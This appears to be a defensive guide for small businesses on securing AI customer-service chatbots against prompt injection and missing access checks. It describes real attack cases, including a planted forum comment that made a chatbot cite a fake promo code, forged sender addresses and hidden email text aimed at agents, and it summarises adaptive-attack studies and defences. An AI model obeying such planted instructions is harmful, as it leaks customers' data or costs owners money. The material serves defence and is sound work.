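Inti De Ceukelaire, of the bug bounty company Intigriti, found a wider range of problems in 2026 and earned more than $50,000 in rewards over a few weekends. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire (2026), in *Hacking AI customer service agents*, explain that many chatbots offer to email a transcript, and that an attacker could use this feature to send a victim a fraudulent message from the company's real support address. Some chatbots that handled email also trusted the sender's address, which is easy to forge. When an attacker forged a victim's address, these chatbots would look up the victim's account and, in some cases, send the attacker a copy of the answer.

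Some of the other findings depended on what the model read. One support system copied pages from the company's website, including a forum where users could comment. De Ceukelaire posted a comment there mentioning a promotional code that did not exist. After the next update, the chatbot could present the code to customers and cite the comment as though it were company policy. This is the same attack as the planted review in the shop example, tested on a real system. In another technique, the attacker writes an email that looks innocent to the employee who approves the agent's work but contains different text for the agent.

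These results probably come mainly from larger organisations, because few small ones pay researchers for reports. But Heaton (2026), writing for a Sheffield technology consultancy in *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?*, thinks small businesses should take the same lesson from them. Heaton argues that even a chatbot with no prompt injection problem can do damage if nobody checks who is asking it to act.

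### Prompt injection or a missing check

One way to tell the two kinds of failure apart is to ask whether the attack would still have worked if the model had followed the deployer's instructions perfectly. The chatbot that disclosed other customers' orders did what its developer built it to do, so the failure was a missing access check. The British chatbot's offer of 80% off was the result of prompt injection, because its owner never wanted it to make that offer.

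| Case | Cause | Harm | Size of organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langflow decoys, March 2026 | Server ran strangers' code without a login | Attackers took data from decoys | No real victim |
| My Jedai | Database with no effective login | 571 designers' details and clients' internal chats left open | Fewer than 15 staff |
| Paradox.ai | Default password and missing ownership check | About 64 million chat records left open; researchers viewed five people's details | Large; sold for $1 billion |
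| Jack & Jill | Four minor bugs used together | Any client's account open to takeover | Startup with $20 million in funding |
| Order lookup chatbot | Missing ownership check | Disclosed other customers' addresses | Unnamed |
| Bank chatbot | Chat page ran code hidden in outsiders' text | Customers' banking sessions open to takeover | Bank |
| Comics shop chatbot | Prompt injection | Owner pays for unrelated AI use | Online shop |
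| UK discount chatbot | Prompt injection | Dispute over an order worth more than £8,000 | Small business |

Missing logins and access checks caused the failures that exposed the most data. Prompt injection caused the two at the bottom, where a shop lost money or could have. Companies that test AI systems describe a similar pattern. SRLabs' *AI Security* reports that the easiest way into the deployments the company tested was an ordinary weakness, such as a debugging page left on or an account with too many privileges. In one large organisation, SRLabs found that a debugging setting on an online AI agent exposed access tokens, which gave access to the profiles of millions of current and former staff without any need to attack the model.

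Researchers have more reason to look for open databases than for chatbots that give discounts, so the cases are better evidence of what causes large leaks than of how often each kind of attack happens.

Many systems have both problems. Hackread's *Eurostar Accused Researchers of Blackmail for Reporting AI Chatbot Flaws* reports that researchers from Pen Test Partners found Eurostar's chatbot was open to prompt injection and failed to verify chat identifiers. The shop's assistant also has both problems. If its owner added an ownership check to the order lookup, visitors could no longer ask for strangers' orders, but a planted review could still redirect the transcript of a customer who had passed the check. If she made the model impossible to manipulate but left the lookup as it was, any visitor with an order number could still read a stranger's address.

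The problems that matter most to a small organisation depend on how it deploys language models. For a firm with an open Langflow or Chroma server, securing the login is far more urgent than guarding against manipulative prompts. A firm that uses a well-run hosted chatbot leaves most ordinary security flaws to its vendor, so manipulation and excessive permissions make up more of its remaining risk.

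### Why large firms report more breaches

Small organisations appear to be the least exposed in DSIT's survey, where 69% of large businesses had identified a breach or attack in the past year, against 42% of micro businesses. The gap is wider in the figures for cyber crime, which exclude many of the less serious attacks. They are 48% for large businesses, 41% for medium, 24% for small and 17% for micro.

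Poorer detection in small firms could explain part of the gap. If large firms noticed an attack in 95% of the years they were attacked, and micro firms in 60%, the true rates would be about 73% and 70%. But nobody has measured these detection rates, and such a large difference is hard to believe for phishing, which made up most of the attacks. Phishing emails are visible to the people who receive them, and the owner of a five-person firm may be as likely to recognise one as an office worker at a large company. Poor detection would better explain a gap in attacks that are harder to notice, such as a stranger copying an open database.

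The volume of attacks probably explains more. A company with 250 mailboxes gives phishers more chances than one with five, but being small protects a firm much less than its headcount suggests. Suppose each employee contributes an equal, independent chance that the firm identifies an attack. A 42% chance for a five-person firm then works out at about 10% per employee. At that rate, a firm of 250 would be almost certain to report an attack, but a 69% chance for a firm that size works out at about 0.5% per employee. These figures illustrate the difference but aren't realistic individual risks, because one phishing campaign can reach a whole company and large firms block more of it.

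Larger firms also tend to lose more money, but a smaller loss can hurt a small firm more. Among businesses that identified an attack, about one in twenty medium and large firms put the cost of the most disruptive one at £10,000 or more, while about one in twenty micro and small firms put it at £4,000 or more. A £4,000 loss comes to more than £440 per employee in a firm of nine, while a £10,000 loss comes to £40 per employee in a firm of 250. Micro businesses were also less likely to have a formal plan for responding to an incident (21%, compared with 76% of large businesses).

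None of this measures how exposed language model features are. Phishing depends on how many people a firm employs, while an attack on an AI server depends on whether the server is reachable and out of date. Large firms are more than twice as likely as small ones to use AI, so they probably suffer more attacks on AI features in total, even if each of their deployments is safer.

If a bank and a four-person charity each leave a Langflow server open to the internet, an automated scan will find both. A successful attack on the bank could do more harm in total because the bank has more data to lose. But the bank probably has staff who read security advisories and could close the server that day, while the charity's server may stay open until its IT provider's next visit.

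## Which defences a small team can run

The shop's owner could add a guard prompt that tells the assistant never to email a transcript to a stranger. This makes the model harder to manipulate and works most of the time. She could also have a developer remove the address field from the email tool, so that every transcript goes to the address on the order. A planted review could still take over the assistant, but it could no longer redirect the transcript.

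Guard prompts, injection detectors and newer models lower the chance that manipulation succeeds. Permissions, access checks and spending caps limit the harm when it does. Most published tests cover guard prompts, detectors and models, and the results of those tests depend heavily on how hard the attacker tries.

### Guard prompts and detectors

Xie and colleagues tested a guard prompt and a detector on the support chatbot they had set up for an online retailer. They sent 250 ordinary customer questions and 250 attacks to GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and the much smaller Ministral-3B. The guard prompt told the model to look for signs of manipulation, such as a request to ignore earlier instructions or reveal hidden text, and to refuse politely if it found any. The detector, GenTel-Shield, screened each message before it reached the model and blocked those it classed as attacks.

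| Defence | Attacks caught, out of 250 | Ordinary questions wrongly flagged, out of 250 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 3 | 0 | Under 3% |
| Guard prompt | 249 or 250 | 0 | 99.8–100% |
| Detector | 204 | 1 | 89.7% |
| Both | 250 | 1 | 99.8% |

F1 combines two measures. Recall is the share of attacks that the defence catches, which for the detector was 204 out of 250, or 81.6%. Precision is the share of flagged messages that really are attacks, which was 204 out of 205, or 99.5%. The formula is

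F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An F1 of almost 90% therefore doesn't mean that the detector caught 90% of the attacks. It missed 46, nearly one in five.

The precision figure would also be much lower in a real shop, because half the messages in the test were attacks. Suppose ten of a shop's 10,000 messages are attacks. At the rates in the test, the detector would catch eight of them and wrongly block about 40 honest customers, so only one alarm in six would be real. This is a rough guess, because the test had only one false alarm in 250 questions, and the true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from almost zero to about 2%.

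The result for undefended models looks worse than it is, because the researchers counted how often a model refused an attack. A model that ignored the attack and gave a harmless answer would apparently have counted as a miss, so the figures don't show that 99% of the attacks would have done damage.

The guard prompt is probably less effective than its result suggests. The team refined it by testing it repeatedly against known attack patterns, and the final text names some specific tricks, such as fake "system patch" notices. The attacks came from the research project that produced the detector, so they may have suited the detector too. Xie and colleagues warn that a prompt tuned this closely may fail in another business or against new attacks. The published prompt also tells the model to judge the user's message, so the test provides little evidence about instructions hidden in a review.

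Guard prompts are still worth having because they slow the chatbot only a little, by between 3% and 13% in the same study, depending on the model and the server.

### Attackers who change their approach

Testing a defence against a fixed set of attacks doesn't show how well it works against an attacker who tries something else after failing. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who did this. In one method, a language model wrote several attack texts, software scored how close each came to working, and the model rewrote the best ones and tried again.

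Two of the defences used prompts. One marked off parts of the input with special symbols, and the other repeated the user's request after the untrusted text to keep the model following it. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defences, but the adaptive attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against both.

Detectors did little better. The adaptive attack beat three of the four more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time. One text that got through presented deleting a file as company policy for logging rescheduled meetings. It read like an ordinary office memo, so a detector strict enough to block it would also block many legitimate ones. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) similarly reports that a filter that cleans incoming text failed noticeably only after the attacker adapted to it.

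Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers plenty of computing power and showed them the detectors' confidence scores, so these success rates don't mean that nine out of ten people who attack a small organisation will succeed. The researchers still recommend detectors as one limited layer, because a detector can stop people who copy a known trick from the internet.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) measured how long individual defences lasted. The researchers put three secrets, including a database access ID, in a chatbot's system prompt and had another model send it ten attacks per round. After 25 rounds, or 250 attacks, all the defences that relied on a model had begun to leak, but none had leaked everything. A filter on incoming messages collapsed in round 39, simple security rules in round 49, and rules repeated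 at both ends of the prompt in round 277. A test with 250 attacks, like the one on the retailer's chatbot, would have ended before any of these collapses.

In one study, researchers recorded no leaks in at least 15,000 attacks on a filter that used ordinary code to block any reply containing text from the system prompt. However, they counted a leak only if a reply contained a secret, the chatbot's name or a run of words from the prompt, which is nearly the same test the filter applied. A reply that spelled a secret backwards could therefore have passed the filter without counting as a leak. The company behind the study also sells security testing. The result supports checking replies in code, but a deployer can protect a password more reliably by keeping it out of the prompt.

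Combining defences helped more than the paper's headline suggests. With every defence on except the output filter, 23 of 5,000 attacks extracted fragments of the prompt, and none extracted a secret.

An attacker can't easily make hundreds of attempts through a shop's reviews, because each one means posting a new review and waiting for the software to copy it. But thousands of sites share a few plugins and near-identical instructions, so an attacker could install the same plugin on their own site, test attacks there, and post only the version that worked.

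### How well current models resist

Anthropic's recent models do very well on the company's own tests. The Decoder reports that attacks on Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 scenarios where it operated a web browser. In a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos 5.1, the *System Card* (2026), calls the model the most robust yet on an outside benchmark of indirect attacks. TechRepublic reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models failed on about 3% to 4% of indirect attacks.

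A model's resistance to attack depends on the setting and the number of attempts, so a single number can't describe it. For the older Claude Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reports that 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment all failed. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded without extra safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate had reached 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them.

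Some protection also comes from outside the model. Anthropic found that new safeguards in its browser product cut the success rate of attacks on Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 1.4%. A team that calls a Claude model from its own software may not get the same safeguards.

The toughest recent test is Google DeepMind's *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), in which 16 AI agents worked together on each attack. The agents shared notes, could see each other's best attempts, and had up to 320 tries between them. In each of 100 scenarios, they had to make a model call a tool unrelated to the user's request. A model "resisted" a scenario if every try failed.

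| Model under attack | Resisted after 150 tries | Resisted after all 320 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1% | 1% |

The attacking agents ran on Gemini 4 Argon, Google's strongest model in the test. When they ran on weaker Gemini models, Gemini 4 Argon resisted all 100 scenarios for 150 tries. So the same model can look unbreakable or clearly breakable depending on which model runs the attack, and attackers' models keep improving too.

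The researchers deliberately made the test hard for the defenders. They switched off Google's protections outside the model and chose harmless tool calls as the attackers' goals, such as logging blood pressure, so that a model couldn't resist just by recognising danger. A separate, milder test kept those protections on and used harmful goals. Attackers with 25 tries succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of the 80 scenarios in that test.

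The differences between models matter a lot to small deployers. Vendors of cheap chatbots have good reason to choose the Flash models, Google's faster and cheaper line, or open-weight models like the last three in the table, which anyone can download and run. A shop owner may read that an expensive model is nearly immune to attack while the shop's plugin runs on one that failed against almost every attack. Paying for a better model, if the vendor offers one, takes minutes and may protect the shop more than any guard prompt. Even so, attacks on Gemini 4 Argon eventually succeeded in a third of the scenarios, so the shop still needs to limit what its assistant can do.

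### Limiting what a manipulated model can do

Invicti quotes OWASP's advice to build the system around the model so that "nothing important breaks" when someone fools the model, and to stop trying to build a model that nobody can fool. For a small team, this mostly means changing what the model's tools accept and return.

**Narrow permissions.** The shop's order lookup returns a name, an address and a list of goods, but a customer tracking a parcel needs only the delivery status. If the lookup returned only "dispatched, arriving Tuesday", a stranger who manipulated the assistant would learn very little. The lookup's account should also be able to read orders but not change or cancel them.

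**Access checks outside the model.** When a customer logs in, the website's software creates a session that identifies her. When the model requests an order, it should supply only the order number. The software adds the customer's identity from the session, and the database returns the order only if the two match. Even if a visitor convinces the model that she is the warehouse manager, the lookup still uses the identity from her session, which the model cannot change. A shop without customer accounts can email a one-time code to the address on the order and ask the visitor to enter it.

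**Safe handling of output.** The website should treat the model's reply as untrusted text, because a stranger may have influenced it. Displaying replies as plain text stops hidden code from running in the customer's browser, as it could have in the bank's chatbot. It also stops the browser from automatically loading an image whose web address contains stolen data. According to Invicti, OWASP's 2026 list now explicitly covers this method of stealing data.

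**Human approval**, in which a member of staff checks an action before it happens, suits rare and expensive actions such as refunds but works badly for frequent ones. Huang, Huang and Milani Fard (2026), in *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?*, compared seven tools that let models act on a user's computer or in connected software. They warn that users who see many requests start approving them without reading, which they call click fatigue, and that attackers can hide part of a command where the screen cuts it off. A shop's approval screen should therefore show the exact amount and recipient of a refund, taken from the order system and not from the model's summary.

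**Spending caps.** Most suppliers let a team set a monthly spending limit, which stops strangers from running up a large bill. OWASP now recommends limits based on the amount of text processed. Counting messages isn't enough, because one long request can cost far more than a hundred short ones. An attacker can still use up the allowance and make the chatbot unavailable to everybody, so the team also needs a smaller limit for each visitor.

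### The Rule of Two and design patterns

Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", which the company published in October 2025, helps a deployer decide which combinations of abilities to avoid. It says that an agent should have no more than two of these three properties in a single session:

- It processes input from people the deployer can't trust.
- It can reach sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside world.

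An agent that needs all three should act only under supervision, such as a person's approval. The rule resembles Willison's lethal trifecta, but the rule's third property also covers actions like cancelling an order, which do damage without sending data out.

The first property always applies to a public chatbot because anybody can type to it, so the shop has to choose between an assistant that can read orders and one that can act. This makes the assistant less useful, since customers might like to check an order and change its delivery date in the same conversation. The rule can also be too lenient. A chatbot that reads no private data but can issue discount codes has only two of the properties, so the rule allows it, but a persistent visitor could still cost the shop a lot of money.

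Software can also keep untrusted text away from the tools. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner et al., 2025) describes six ways to do this. All six follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action that matters.

| Pattern | How a shop could use it | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list, such as "show delivery status", and the website displays the result without returning it to the model | Customers can't discuss the result with the assistant |
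| Plan, then execute | The model chooses its tool calls before it reads any reviews | It can't react to what it reads, and a review can still distort the answer |
| Map-reduce | A separate model call reads each review and may return only a rating from 1 to 5 | The answer loses detail, and the shop pays for more calls |
| Dual model | One model reads reviews but has no tools, and another has tools but never sees the reviews | Somebody has to build and maintain the software between them |
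| Code, then execute | The model turns the customer's request into a short program, and outside text can only fill in values | It is hard to build, and some tasks fail |
| Context minimisation | Software turns the customer's message into a product search and deletes the message before the model writes its answer | The answer may miss details of what the customer asked |

The loss of usefulness can be modest. Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL, a system they built on the "code, then execute" idea, completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes a related Microsoft system, FIDES, which tracks where information came from and uses fixed rules to block indirect injection.

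A twelve-person shop will not build CaMeL, but it can get much of the benefit by running two simple assistants instead of one. The public assistant uses product pages and reviews to answer questions, and has no access to orders. The other serves only logged-in customers, and can look up their own orders but never reads reviews. A review planted by an attacker then reaches only the public assistant, where the only data to steal is what customers type into the chat.

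### The shop's changes in order

The table lists the changes roughly in order of how much protection each gives per hour of work. The hours are illustrative and apply if the plugin has the necessary settings and the shop pays a developer for the rest.

| Change | Work | Attack it stops or limits | What customers lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the order lookup with a link to the customer's account page | 30 minutes | Visitors reading strangers' orders; planted reviews stealing order details | They have to click and log in |
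| Switch off emailed transcripts | 15 minutes | Planted reviews redirecting a transcript; fraudulent emails from the shop's own address | They have to copy the chat themselves |
| Set a monthly spending cap and a limit per visitor | 30 minutes | Strangers using the chatbot as a free AI service; long runs of repeated attempts | The chatbot may stop during a busy spell |
| Leave reviews out of the index | 1 hour | Planted instructions and invented promotional codes | No answers based on other buyers' experience |
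| Add a guard prompt | 1 hour | Casual bargaining and tricks copied from the internet | An occasional refusal of an honest question |
| Show replies as plain text, with links only to the shop's own site | 2 hours | Leaks through images and links; code running in the browser | No pictures in the chat |
| Bring back the order lookup with an access check | 2 days | Visitors reading strangers' orders, without giving up the feature | They have to log in or type a code |
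| Add an injection detector | 1 day, plus a fee | Known attacks that the guard prompt misses | Slower answers and some false alarms |

Removing the order lookup comes first because the shop's website already has an account page with a login, and the assistant can tell customers to find their orders there. Without the lookup, the assistant can't access private orders, so the shop no longer depends on the model to protect them. The first five changes take just over three hours in total.

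Emailing the transcript would still be dangerous without the lookup, because customers type their own addresses and complaints into the chat. If customers use the feature, a developer could keep it and send transcripts only to a confirmed address. That would take perhaps two hours instead of 15 minutes.

Excluding reviews may be difficult because many plugins copy everything on a page. If the plugin has no setting to exclude them, the owner can switch off automatic copying and upload the product descriptions as a file. She would then have to update the file whenever the products change.

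None of these changes reliably prevents somebody from persuading the assistant to offer 80% off. The guard prompt helps, but the checkout also needs to accept only codes that staff have created. Staff need to know that a discount quoted in a customer's comments isn't valid until a person has approved it. The customer may still argue, but the assistant can't grant a discount by itself.

The detector comes last because of its price and because the earlier changes leave it little to protect. It would rank higher for a firm whose assistant has to read and answer incoming email, because that firm can't exclude text from strangers.

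The owner should then try the attacks herself. She can ask for an order that isn't hers, and post a harmless planted review on a test product. A check in code is much easier to test than a guard prompt because it applies the same rule every time. If the database blocks a logged-in customer from seeing a stranger's order, rephrasing the request won't change the result. A guard prompt that stops 20 attempts may still fail on the next one. She should repeat the tests whenever the vendor adds a tool or changes the model, since an update could switch something back on.

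### Building, buying and what to ask

A shop that has its own assistant built controls everything in the table. It can put the access check where it belongs and keep reviews away from the tools. But somebody has to install updates, replace the model when the supplier retires it, and retest after each change. If the shop pays a developer only for the initial build, the assistant may be less safe in its third year than in its first month.

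A chatbot vendor spreads the upkeep over thousands of customers, but the firm then depends on code it can't inspect and on the settings the vendor offers. Buying is usually the better choice for a firm with no developer if the chatbot only answers questions. The risk grows when the firm connects a bought chatbot to its own orders or mailbox, because the vendor doesn't know who should see what. The firm can still buy the chat window and pay a developer for the two days of work on the access check.

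Before connecting anything, an owner can ask a vendor these questions:

- How does the order lookup know who the customer is? The answer should involve a login or a code. "The assistant asks for their name" is a bad answer.
- Can I fix who receives emails, and switch off each tool separately?
- Does your software mark text from web pages as outside material, or does it mix that text with my instructions?
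- Can I leave out reviews, and can I see which passages the assistant used for an answer?
- Which model will I get, and who decides when it changes?
- Do you store my data separately from other customers' data?
- How do people report a security flaw to you, and how long did you take to fix the last one?

If a vendor answers every question by saying its AI can recognise attacks, the owner learns how the vendor makes manipulation less likely, but not what would happen if an attack worked.

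If the vendor quotes a success rate, the owner should ask how many attempts the attackers had, whether they could adapt, and whether the tested safeguards are switched on in the product she is buying. Even model suppliers report these details inconsistently. VentureBeat compared what four of them had published as of spring 2026. Anthropic gave results for four kinds of use, with repeated attempts. OpenAI gave a single score for one kind of use, and Google had published no injection results for its Gemini 3 models. OpenAI and Google have since published more, but a small vendor may have run no tests.

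### Secure defaults and shared guidance

A vendor could do the work once for all its customers instead of leaving each owner to ask seven questions and change eight settings. About 8,000 sites used the plugins that accepted forged conversation histories. Spending an hour on each site would take one person about four years of full-time work, and most owners would never start.

The platform that Xie and colleagues built removes obvious personal details from uploaded documents before indexing them, keeps each client's data separate, and adds a guard prompt and a detector. It was a university project with one published case, so it shows that a platform can include these protections, but not that a vendor could make money from them.

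Telling users to change an unsafe default works less well, as the open Chroma databases showed. Many of Chroma's users were probably developers, and shop owners are even less likely to act on a warning in the documentation.

Some safer defaults would take vendors little effort. A plugin could install with every tool switched off, send email only to confirmed addresses, leave out visitors' comments, and come with a spending cap. Owners could then turn on what they need, ideally after reading one sentence about the risks. But a chatbot that does less on the first day may lose customers to one that does more, and buyers can't see the extra safety. Vendors are therefore most likely to adopt defaults that nobody notices, such as labelling outside text properly. They may need pressure from insurers, large clients or the law before they switch off features that attract customers.

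Defaults also don't suit every business. A vendor can make "send only to the address on the order" the default, but a florist may have a good reason to email the person receiving the flowers, and will probably turn the setting off entirely if it gets in the way. The vendor can make this less likely by offering a narrow exception, such as one extra address that the customer has confirmed, next to the switch that allows any address.

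Shared guidance is cheaper to produce than new software. The specialists whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked a free, curated hub of AI security tools and guidance as the most cost-effective of the priorities they considered, and ranked permission frameworks for agents third in importance. The paper discloses that some of its authors work for companies that sell AI security services, though a free hub would not obviously increase their sales.

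A hub would probably do little for shop owners directly. Fewer than one in five small UK businesses had heard of the government's existing cyber security guides, and there is no reason to expect a more specialised website to do better. The hub could help the people owners already ask, such as outside IT providers, web designers and plugin makers. An IT provider who looks after 50 small firms could learn once how to check an assistant's permissions and then do it for all of them. Such a provider would get more use from a one-page checklist for each popular plugin, listing every risky setting, than from another general explanation of prompt injection.
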